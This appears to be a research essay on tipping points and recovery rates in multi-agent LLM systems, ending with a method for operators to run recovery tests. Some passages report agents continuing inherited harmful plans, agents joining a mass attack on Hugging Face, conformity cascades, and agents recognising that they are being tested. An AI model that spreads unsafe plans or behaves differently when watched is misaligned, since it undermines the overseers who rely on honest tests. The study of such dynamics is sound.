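Quick recovery is desirable only if the group was in a good state before the perturbation. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three agents talk to one another without a set topic. The researchers represented the meaning of every ten rounds as a vector and used the distance between vectors to measure how far the conversation had moved. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their conversation soon stopped moving further from its starting point. Human discussions on Reddit about matched topics covered a wider range of meanings.

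Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied. One was to insert unrelated text every 30 rounds in 200-round conversations, with three runs per condition. Each insertion briefly displaced the conversation, which then returned to low diversity. They compare this to a struck piano string and suggest that the force pulling the conversation back is proportional to its displacement. The recovery rate is based on the same linear approximation, but they didn't fit a rate. They measured once every ten rounds, which gave them only about three readings between insertions. They varied possible drivers, such as the randomness of the models' word choice, only in separate experiments without the insertions.

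The quick return means that the repetitive state is stable and hard to leave, which is a problem for anyone who wants new ideas from the agents. The same is true of the overgrazed state in the grazing model. At a grazing pressure of 2.0, the overgrazed pasture returns to its overgrazed state after small shocks at a rate of 0.41, almost as fast as the green pasture's recovery rate of 0.47. At 2.5, the green pasture's rate has dropped to 0.19 and the overgrazed pasture's has risen to 0.66. Testing only the overgrazed pasture would therefore show faster recovery from shocks as the chance of restoring the pasture fell.

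The agents' memory may explain part of the return. In each round, an agent sees a short stretch of recent dialogue, along with older exchanges that the program retrieves from long-term memory. Inserted text soon drops out of the recent dialogue, and the retrieved exchanges could steer the conversation back to its earlier subjects.

Some groups recover too fast for anyone to measure a rate. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) describes three kinds of shock to a system of 32 agents: removing a random agent, removing the best-connected agent, and replacing the models behind a quarter of the agents. The quality of the group's work recovered within one iteration each time. If the recovery rate λ were 6 per iteration, 0.2% of the initial loss would remain after one iteration, and if λ had halved to 3, 5% would remain. Ordinary variation in quality could easily hide that difference. When each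 task starts afresh, a shock to one task may also have no effect on the next, and quality then returns at once however close the group is to failing. A recovery test needs a state variable that carries over from one task to the next, such as a backlog of unfinished work or a shared belief.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studied agents that decided how much to contribute to their community and developed expectations about what members ought to give. It replaced four agents with newcomers whose expectations were half the community's level, at either round 10 or round 20, and followed the group for five more rounds. The gap between the newcomers and the rest almost closed after the replacement at round 20, but not after the one at round 10. Of these studies, this one comes closest to running the same recovery test under two conditions. However, the conditions differ in the age of the norm,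 and nobody has shown that young norms are close to a tipping point. The newcomers also stayed in the group, so the gap measures how quickly they conformed as well as how well the norm held.

### Whether a disturbance fades or spreads

In a group of agents that read one another's answers, whether a disturbance fades depends on how strongly each agent follows the others. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this influence for 56 human values. Agents answered ten questions about a value, and another model scored their support for it from 0 to 10. The researchers shifted the answers that an agent saw from its peers and fitted a straight line to its own score:

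y = βx̄ + c

Here x̄ is the peers' average score, y is the agent's score, and the slope β is the agent's susceptibility. A β of 0.5 means the agent's score moves half a point when its peers' average moves one point.

Liu and colleagues then arranged agents in layers of five, where each layer read the previous layer's answers, and disturbed only the first layer. If the linear relation holds, each layer multiplies the deviation by β, so the recovery rate is λ = −ln β per round. For the three values they tested, with susceptibilities (β) of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28, this gives return times of about 50, 1.9 and 0.8 rounds. As predicted, the deviation lasted many rounds at 0.98 and faded quickly at 0.28, but they didn't fit a decay rate.

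This is the best evidence so far that recovery in an agent group slows in a predictable way. At β = 1, a disturbance would never fade. However, the three susceptibilities belong to three different values, so the experiment compares different systems instead of moving one system towards a threshold. Prompts that made agents more open to others generally raised β, as did more varied answers from peers. A proper test could use either to move one system towards the threshold. Average susceptibility also varied by model, from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, which implies return times of 0.9 and 2.0 rounds. In a three-step writing pipeline, by contrast, a shift introduced at the first step hardly faded.

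*Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives a similar slowing in a mathematical model of coordinating agents that aren't language models. The agents' return time grows without limit as the coupling between them approaches the strength at which coordination breaks down.

Groups can also become unstable by overcorrecting. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares how people and agents adjust their guesses after feedback on the group's total. Human groups tended to underreact, while agent groups more often made large corrections and kept changing their guesses.

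Suppose a group corrects a fraction g of its error in each round, which leaves 1 − g of the error. At g = 0.5, half the error remains. At g = 1.5, the group overshoots by half, and at 1.9 it overshoots by 90%. At 2 it swings back and forth forever. Raising g from 0.5 to 1 speeds recovery, but raising it further slows recovery again, so faster recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the group is moving away from instability. The study fits the slope of the group's reaction to feedback, which could serve as a measure of g, but it doesn't include a deliberate shock to a settled group.

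Unsafe behaviour can also spread from agent to agent. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe this as an epidemic in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper prompted by an incident in which about 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. In their account, an agent occasionally starts a prohibited course of action spontaneously. Other agents that see its work may continue the plan, and affected agents may recognise the problem and stop.

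Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents continue an unsafe plan that is already under way, using 20 scenarios and four model set-ups. Agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they inherited such a plan. Wu and colleagues didn't observe a chain of agents infecting one another or measure how fast affected agents stopped, so the experiment gives no recovery rate.

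Suppose each affected agent stops misbehaving at a rate of 0.5 per hour and affects others at a rate of 0.4 per hour. The population's recovery rate, λ, is the difference, 0.1 per hour, as at the start of an epidemic. If an agent starts misbehaving on its own once every 100 hours, an average of 0.1 agents are affected at any time. If the rate of spread rises to 0.49, λ falls to 0.01 and the average rises to one agent, although agents start misbehaving on their own no more often. Testing agents one at a time would miss this change, but introducing a few harmless, marked plans and timing how long they last would reveal it.

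This test fails if agents need to hear something from several others before they adopt it. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents didn't adopt a belief without reinforcement from others, but almost always adopted it with reinforcement. A belief held by a few isolated agents would therefore die out quickly even in a group where a larger cluster of believers could convert most members, so the test wouldn't reveal how large a cluster is needed. The spread also depended on the network's structure. Cascades reached 67% of agents on average when neighbours tended to share neighbours, and 43% when the links were mostly random.

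Agents may also be worse than people at undoing a cascade. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When agents could see earlier recommendation counts, runaway cascades drove the results increasingly far from the songs' own appeal. The agents followed the crowd far more than people do, and their cascades were less self-correcting.

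### Tipping points in shared opinions

The clearest evidence that agent populations can have tipping points comes from experiments on opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies agents that see one another's opinions and tend to conform. The researchers added stubborn agents that never change their minds, and varied their share and which opinion they held step by step. The population kept its opinion until the stubborn share reached a critical value, then switched abruptly. When the researchers reversed the changes, it switched back at a different value. This is hysteresis, as in the shallow lakes, and it appeared even though no agent remembered past interactions. The stubborn share is a driver, but the researchers didn't measure recovery rate by disturbing the population at each level and timing its return.

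A simple model predicts what such a test would find. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examines an earlier result by De Marzo, Castellano and García, who found that an agent adopts an opinion with probability

P = ½[1 + tanh(km)]

where m is the average opinion it sees, from −1 (everyone against) to 1 (everyone in favour), and k is its tendency to follow the majority. Suppose a share s of the population is stubbornly against, and each of the other agents reconsiders once per unit of time on average. If m is now the average opinion of those other agents, it changes as

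dm/dt = tanh(k[(1 − s)m − s]) − m

With k = 2, this equation has a fold at a stubborn share of about 15.9%. Solving it below the fold gives:

| Stubborn share | Average opinion of the others | Distance to basin edge | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If real agents follow this rule, recovery tests should work well, because λ and the distance to the basin edge fall together. An experimenter could test recovery by switching a few agents' opinions. If 10% of the agents were stubborn, the population would recover unless the experimenter switched about 31% of the others. If 15% were stubborn, switching 13% of the others would be enough to prevent recovery.

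A small population could tip by chance more easily than a large one, because its average opinion fluctuates more. With n persuadable agents, the variance of the average opinion is about (1 − m²)/(nλ). If 15% of agents are stubborn, the edge of the basin is less than two standard deviations away in a population of 100 and 18 standard deviations away in a population of 10,000. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), a committed group tried to overturn an established convention in populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Consistent with this calculation, the outcome became more predictable as the population grew. The size of the group needed also depended on the language model and on which two conventions were competing, so a threshold measured for one model and pair of conventions can't be assumed to hold for another.

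Hysteresis is also stronger on some topics than others. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation* measured a gap between the outward and return paths of about 0.25 for implausible claims and 0 to 0.07 for plausible ones. A population could therefore have a pronounced tipping point on one question and almost none on another.

The number of agents can also act as a driver. De Marzo and colleagues found that groups above a critical size don't reach consensus. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes this limit to agents having more trouble noticing a weak majority in a long list of opinions. As the list gets longer, k falls, and consensus disappears when k reaches 1. With no stubborn agents, the equation gives a recovery rate of 0.83 at k = 2, 0.32 at 1.2 and 0.09 at 1.05. Recovery slows as k approaches 1, but the consensus fades gradually instead of collapsing. *Group size effects and collective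 misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also finds that collective bias changes non-linearly with group size, so small groups are an unreliable guide to large ones.

### Evidence against a common threshold

An apparent tipping point can come mostly from the individual models rather than from interaction between agents. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places agents on a grid, using three small models, and varies the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In all three models, fluctuations in the group's opinion peaked at a certain temperature, as they would near a tipping point. But the peaks came mostly from each model's built-in preference for one answer, which weakened as temperature rose. In one model, this preference dropped almost to zero over a temperature range of 0.2.

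A recovery test could distinguish the two explanations. If agents ignore one another, each returns to its usual pattern of answers the next time it reconsiders. In the equation for opinions, λ would then be 1 at every temperature, however large the fluctuations became. If interaction causes the peak, λ should decrease near the peak.

Experiments on single agents also give mixed results. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested how well agents track a changing situation during long tasks. Small increases in difficulty made little difference at first, but near a boundary they caused a sudden collapse. Stronger models reached the boundary later but still collapsed sharply.

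The same researchers later ran 22 experiments on puzzles, customer service, web research and other tasks. *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027), their paper for a May 2027 conference, reaches the more cautious conclusion that the evidence doesn't support a "universal or sharply defined critical regime". When they deliberately added stress to a puzzle, the collapsed run had the higher stress in 98% of random pairings of a run that collapsed with one that didn't. In ordinary customer-service tasks, early signs of stress ranked the failing run higher in only 62% of pairings, where guessing would give 50%. The difficulty of the task predicted failure about as well.

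The same experiments tested whether agents get stuck in mistaken beliefs. In simulated household tasks, agents left incorrect states quickly but also often left correct ones, so fast recovery from an error didn't mean that an agent would reliably stay correct. The experiments used single agents, so the results don't rule out tipping points in groups, where conformity adds feedback. They do suggest that a sharp threshold seen in a controlled task may be hard to find in ordinary work.

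Two other studies contain parts of the still-missing experiment. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) measures how long agents take to agree on a name at different sampling temperatures. This time grew exponentially with temperature in some models but barely changed in a Mistral model. However, the agents started in disagreement, and the time to reach a consensus needn't match the time to repair one after a small shock. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test with 20 agents and 72 runs, eight for each of nine combinations of two drivers. This design would be large enough to look for slowing if the researchers also displaced a few agents in each run and timed their return.

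## How an operator could run recovery tests on deployed agents

Operators who want to run recovery tests on their agents can borrow much of the method from *chaos engineering*, in which software engineers deliberately cause faults in running systems. A large online service consists of many programs that depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread in ways nobody predicted. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* describes an experiment in four steps. Engineers pick a measurable output that shows normal behaviour, which they call the steady state. They predict that it will stay the same in a control group and a disturbed group, introduce a fault such as a crashed server into the disturbed group, and look for a difference between the two.

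Netflix tests its live service by making parts of it fail for some real viewers. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bookmark service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching. To test whether people can still watch videos when this service fails, Netflix's platform makes two small copies of a cluster of 180 servers, with two servers in each copy. It sends 1% of users to each copy, makes requests to the bookmark service fail in one of them, and compares how many videos start per second. The platform counts successes and failures every second and stops the experiment early if the fault harms too many viewers. All experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region, and they run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work.

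This is already close to a recovery test, with a state variable, a planned disturbance, a control group and a stopping rule. But the engineers want to know whether the service works during the fault, so they don't need to time its recovery afterwards. When chaos engineers do use recovery time, they usually just check that it is within a limit. AWS's guidance for companies that run agents on its cloud, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends injecting faults at least monthly, outside production, and setting an acceptable recovery time for each scenario. If the limit is five minutes, a system that recovers in one minute passes, and it still passes a few months later when it takes four, even though a recovery test is meant to detect that slowing.

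Such tests are cheap enough to repeat often. In *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025) had language models plan the experiment, run it and repair the weaknesses it exposed. One cycle cost $0.21 to $0.84 and took 11 to 25 minutes. However, they restrict the tool to development environments for security reasons.

### Faults in agent systems

Researchers now inject faults into agents in much the same way. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) made agents' tools time out, return partial data or refuse requests. At a medium fault level, success rates fell by 7.5% for simple agents and by 10% for agents that also review their own mistakes. Gupta defines a "critical threshold" as the point where reliability drops below a level the evaluator considers acceptable. Because the evaluator chooses that level, the threshold isn't a tipping point, and the experiment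 tested only two fault levels, too few to locate one.

AgentChaos is a tool that corrupts the responses agents get from their language model. Its project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 fault settings. One is a pulse, in which the first three calls fail and the rest succeed, and another is a press, in which every call fails. Faults lowered success rates by up to about 50 percentage points on average, but the page doesn't report return times. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) terminated agents at random while the agents were developing software. Accuracy fell from 71% to 7% in MetaGPT, a standard system, but only from 75% to 71% in their own system, which replaces agents that stop responding or do poor work.

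In the largest of these studies, *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or altered messages between agents in more than 29,000 trials and matched these with undisturbed runs. About 80% of the runs that received a fault failed, though some would have failed anyway. When the deciding agent had a second, direct path to the evidence, 53% of runs succeeded, compared with about 3% in the two other layouts. Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the faults didn't affect the second path.

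Zhou and colleagues also looked at what happened after a fault. In 110 runs, they removed a table that the agent had requested from a website. The agent later obtained another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. This shows how the agents recovered, but they still scored each run as a success or a failure.

Most fault tests on agents report a success rate, which shows how much damage a fault does under one set of conditions, but not how fast the system recovers or how much worse conditions could get before it stops recovering. *ResMAS* (2026) comes closer to finding that limit by measuring performance as each agent becomes more likely to answer at random, but it varies this condition without also applying a brief disturbance. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) comes closer to measuring recovery speed, since it measures the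 extra work an agent needs to get back to acceptable performance.

### One second of delay

In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) paused a group of programming agents for one second, either during the first call to the language model or when one agent sent its plan to the next. They divided the extra running time by the length of the pause and called the result *amplification*. A value of 1 means that a one-second pause made the run one second longer.

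They tested two systems on 30 programming tasks, with five runs of each task per condition. The first was a simple demonstration in which a planner writes a plan and a coder carries it out. The second was ChatDev, in which several specialised agents design, write and test software by talking to one another:

| System | Delayed step | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder | Call to the language model | 1.05 | 1.04 |
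| Planner and coder | Message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Call to the language model | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

Seyedghorban and colleagues attribute the high values in ChatDev to small disturbances that cascade through many later steps. The medians are low, so a minority of very long runs produced much of the average.

Those long runs may have had little to do with the pause. A pause doesn't change what any agent reads, so one second seems unlikely to cause nearly a minute of extra work unless something in the workflow depends on timing, such as a timeout. Language models' answers also vary at random, which makes some runs much longer than others. The researchers don't report how much running times varied. If the standard deviation were 200 seconds, comparing 150 delayed runs with 150 undisturbed ones would give the mean amplification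 a standard error of 23. Comparing two sets of undisturbed runs in the same way would show how much of the amplification is due to chance.

Amplification could still be useful in a recovery test. If each step passed on a fixed share r of its extra delay to the next step, the total extra delay would be 1/(1 − r) times the original pause. If amplification then grew from 2 to 10 as the workload increased, r would have risen from 50% to 90%, and the disturbance would be fading more slowly. Seyedghorban and colleagues didn't vary the workload or any other driver.

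### A recovery test step by step

An operator could turn these fault tests into an estimate of the distance to a threshold as follows:

1. Choose a state variable that carries over from one hour to the next, such as the backlog of unfinished tasks. A count of error messages would be a poor choice, because about a fifth of the failures that Zhou and colleagues could check gave no immediate sign.
2. Choose a driver, such as the number of tasks arriving per hour, the rate of messages or the number of agents, and hold it constant.
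3. Save the state of the whole population, start many copies and wait until they settle.
4. Disturb some of the copies and leave the others as controls.
5. Subtract the controls' average from the disturbed copies' average and fit an exponential curve to the later part of the return. Its rate is λ.
6. Repeat the test at three or more levels of the driver. Two results always lie on a straight line, so only a third can show whether a straight line is the right shape.
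7. Extrapolate both λ and λ² to zero, since the right choice depends on the type of tipping point.
8. Raise the driver in spare copies, slowly, until they fail, and compare the result with the forecast.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose 200 agents work through a shared queue. A longer queue keeps more of them busy, but they also spend more time reading it and repeating one another's work. If B is the backlog and L the number of tasks that arrive per hour,

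dB/dt = L − B/(1 + (B/2000)²)

The second term is the number of tasks the agents finish per hour. It peaks at 1,000, when the backlog is 2,000. There is therefore a fold at 1,000 tasks an hour, and beyond it the backlog grows without limit. The operator, who doesn't know this equation, runs tests at three loads:

| Tasks arriving per hour | Normal backlog | λ per hour | Return time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
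| 600 | 667 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| 900 | 1,254 | 0.31 | 3.2 |

At each load, the agents finish tasks as fast as they arrive, so a test that scored completed tasks would show no change. The average wait rises by only 25%, from 67 to 84 minutes, while λ falls by 57%.

At each load, the operator adds 300 tasks to the queue in 20 copies, removes 300 in another 20 and leaves 20 alone. At 900 tasks an hour, the copies with extra tasks have a recovery rate of 0.26 and those with fewer tasks have a rate of 0.37, because the pull back weakens towards the edge of the basin. The average is within 1% of the true value, so testing in both directions largely cancels the error from using a large pulse. However, it pushes half of the disturbed copies towards the edge, which is acceptable for copies but less so for the live population.

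A straight line fitted to the three values of λ² reaches zero at 967 tasks an hour, and one fitted to λ reaches zero at 1,145. At 900 tasks an hour, the operator would estimate a remaining margin of either 67 or 245 tasks an hour. When the operator slowly raises the load on spare copies of the agent, the copies fail at about 1,000, so the λ² forecast was closer and slightly low, which is the safe direction.

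Running the copies takes a lot of compute, even if saving and copying a population takes little. Sixty copies at each of three loads, each observed for three return times, would process nearly a million tasks. An operator could reduce the number of tasks by using fewer copies, but the error in λ would be larger.

Measuring λ is useful even if an operator can drive copies to failure, because a crash test only locates the copies' threshold, and the live population may have a different one. The operator can apply a small pulse to both. Suppose that at 800 tasks an hour the live population recovers at 0.31 per hour, instead of the 0.48 measured in the copies. The copies recover at 0.31 when the load is 900, so the live population's margin is probably closer to 100 tasks an hour than to 200. This estimate assumes that λ falls with load in a similar way in both.

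### A threshold calculated in advance

If the operator has a good model of how the agents interact, the threshold can come from the model instead of from a crash test. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, published in March 2026, contains a simple example. Two agents try to bring their actions into line without seeing each other. They respond only to a shared record of past disagreement, which gradually fades. If d is the disagreement between them and S the value of the record, then in each round

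S_next = (1 − γ)S + βd

d_next = d − 4ηβS

Here γ is the share of the record that fades per round, η is how strongly the agents react, and β is the strength of the coupling between the agents and the record. Because the record contains old disagreement, the agents keep correcting after they have already agreed, and they overshoot. The swings die away only if 4ηβ² is less than γ, so the threshold is

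β_c = √(γ/4η)

In the paper's simulations this is about 1.58. At a coupling of 1.55 the swings took a long time to die away, and at 1.65 they grew.

The equations also predict the result of every recovery test below the threshold. Once the coupling is strong enough to cause swings, they shrink at a rate of

λ = −½ ln(1 − γ + 4ηβ²)

per round. Setting γ = 0.2 and η = 0.02, which gives the same threshold of 1.58, produces these predictions:

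| Coupling β | λ per round | Return time (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 0.064 | 16 |
| 1.25 | 0.039 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 0.010 | 99 |

An operator could compare these predictions with measured recovery rates. If the population took 50 rounds to recover at a coupling of 1.25, the model would be wrong, and its threshold might be wrong too.

This threshold is the round-by-round version of a Hopf bifurcation, so λ falls roughly in a straight line as the coupling approaches it. Extrapolating λ from the tests at 1.0 and 1.25 gives a threshold of 1.64, which is slightly too high, while extrapolating λ² gives 1.40, which is much too low. In the backlog example, λ² gave the better forecast. The shape of the recovery can help the operator choose between the two, because the backlog returns without overshooting, while the disagreement swings back and forth. At a coupling of 1.25, each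 swing takes about 17 rounds.

The model was tested only in simulation. To apply it to language-model agents, an operator would first have to identify what serves as the shared record and measure all three constants. The equations are also linear, so below the threshold the simulated agents recover from a shock of any size. The model therefore predicts when recovery will fail, but it can't be used to estimate the largest shock a real population could survive.

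### From copies to the live population

Many agent populations have no fixed equilibrium because the workload changes during the day and the agents' memories keep growing. Undisturbed control copies can correct for drift that affects every copy equally, but copies also drift apart because language models sample their answers randomly. Before disturbing any copies, the operator should check that the average of the controls settles or at least changes predictably, since otherwise there is no λ to measure.

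Recovery times also vary widely. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) compares three designs for handling failed tools. Its proposed design recovered in less than a millisecond, while agents that consulted a language model at every recovery step took 1 to 2.5 seconds per failure. The third design never recovered from some combinations of failures and silently skipped steps. Wrong information can take longer to do damage. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) traces disturbances through long scientific tasks. For two kinds of disturbance, 74% and 58% of failures appeared only two or more turns later, when the agent used the affected information. Of the effects that lasted beyond the turn in which they appeared, only 17% disappeared before the end of the task. An operator who stopped measuring after a few seconds would record a quick recovery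 and miss these delayed failures.

The operator should examine each copy's recovery as well as the average, which can hide slow cases. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the instructions, background information or tool descriptions that agents received. The average amount of text used in one model's successful runs then rose by 73%, while the median barely changed, because a few runs became much longer. In a recovery test, a curve fitted to the average of all copies could similarly combine many that recover at once with a few that hardly recover.

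Agents that remember an earlier test may respond differently to the next one. Starting every copy from a state saved before any testing avoids this, but agents in the live population will still remember earlier tests. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. The fault-injection tool in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) labels its artificial errors so that logging programs can distinguish them from real ones, and an agent that could read the labels could do the same. A burst of ordinary tasks is harder to recognise as a test than an artificial error is, and it disturbs the backlog directly.

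Sandboxes leave out the people and systems that agents normally deal with. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly favors testing on real traffic because systems behave differently depending on their environment and how people use them. But interrupting live agents can do lasting damage. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) either crashed agent programs after they changed a test database but before they recorded the change, or sent them the same request twice. Simpler programs repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. A program with full safeguards never did, but it ran at about a seventh the speed of the simplest one. On a live system, a repeated action might be a second payment, which doesn't fade with time as the deviation after a pulse should. Temporarily holding back new tasks is safer than stopping agents halfway through their work.

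Netflix's method of limiting harm, which diverts 1% of users to a small separate cluster, also doesn't transfer easily to agents. Viewers mostly don't affect one another, but agents may, and a small group of interacting agents can have a different threshold from a large one. It would be better to disturb 1% of the agents without separating them from the rest, as ecologists do when they clear a small patch of a pasture. But the rest of the population may then hide the effect.

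The hardest case is a population whose agents belong to several companies, because no operator can copy all of it. An operator could copy its own agents and replay recorded messages from the others, but the recordings wouldn't respond to what the copies do. Suppose two companies' populations each correct their own deviations at a rate of 1 per hour, and each also increases the other's deviation by 0.9 times its own deviation per hour. Together they recover at a rate of only 0.1 per hour. A copy of one population that receives recorded messages from the other would recover at a rate of 1 per hour, ten times the true rate for the whole system. A small pulse to one company's live agents would reveal the slow recovery, because the other company's agents would respond to it. The companies would still need to agree on a timetable, since simultaneous pulses would distort both measurements.
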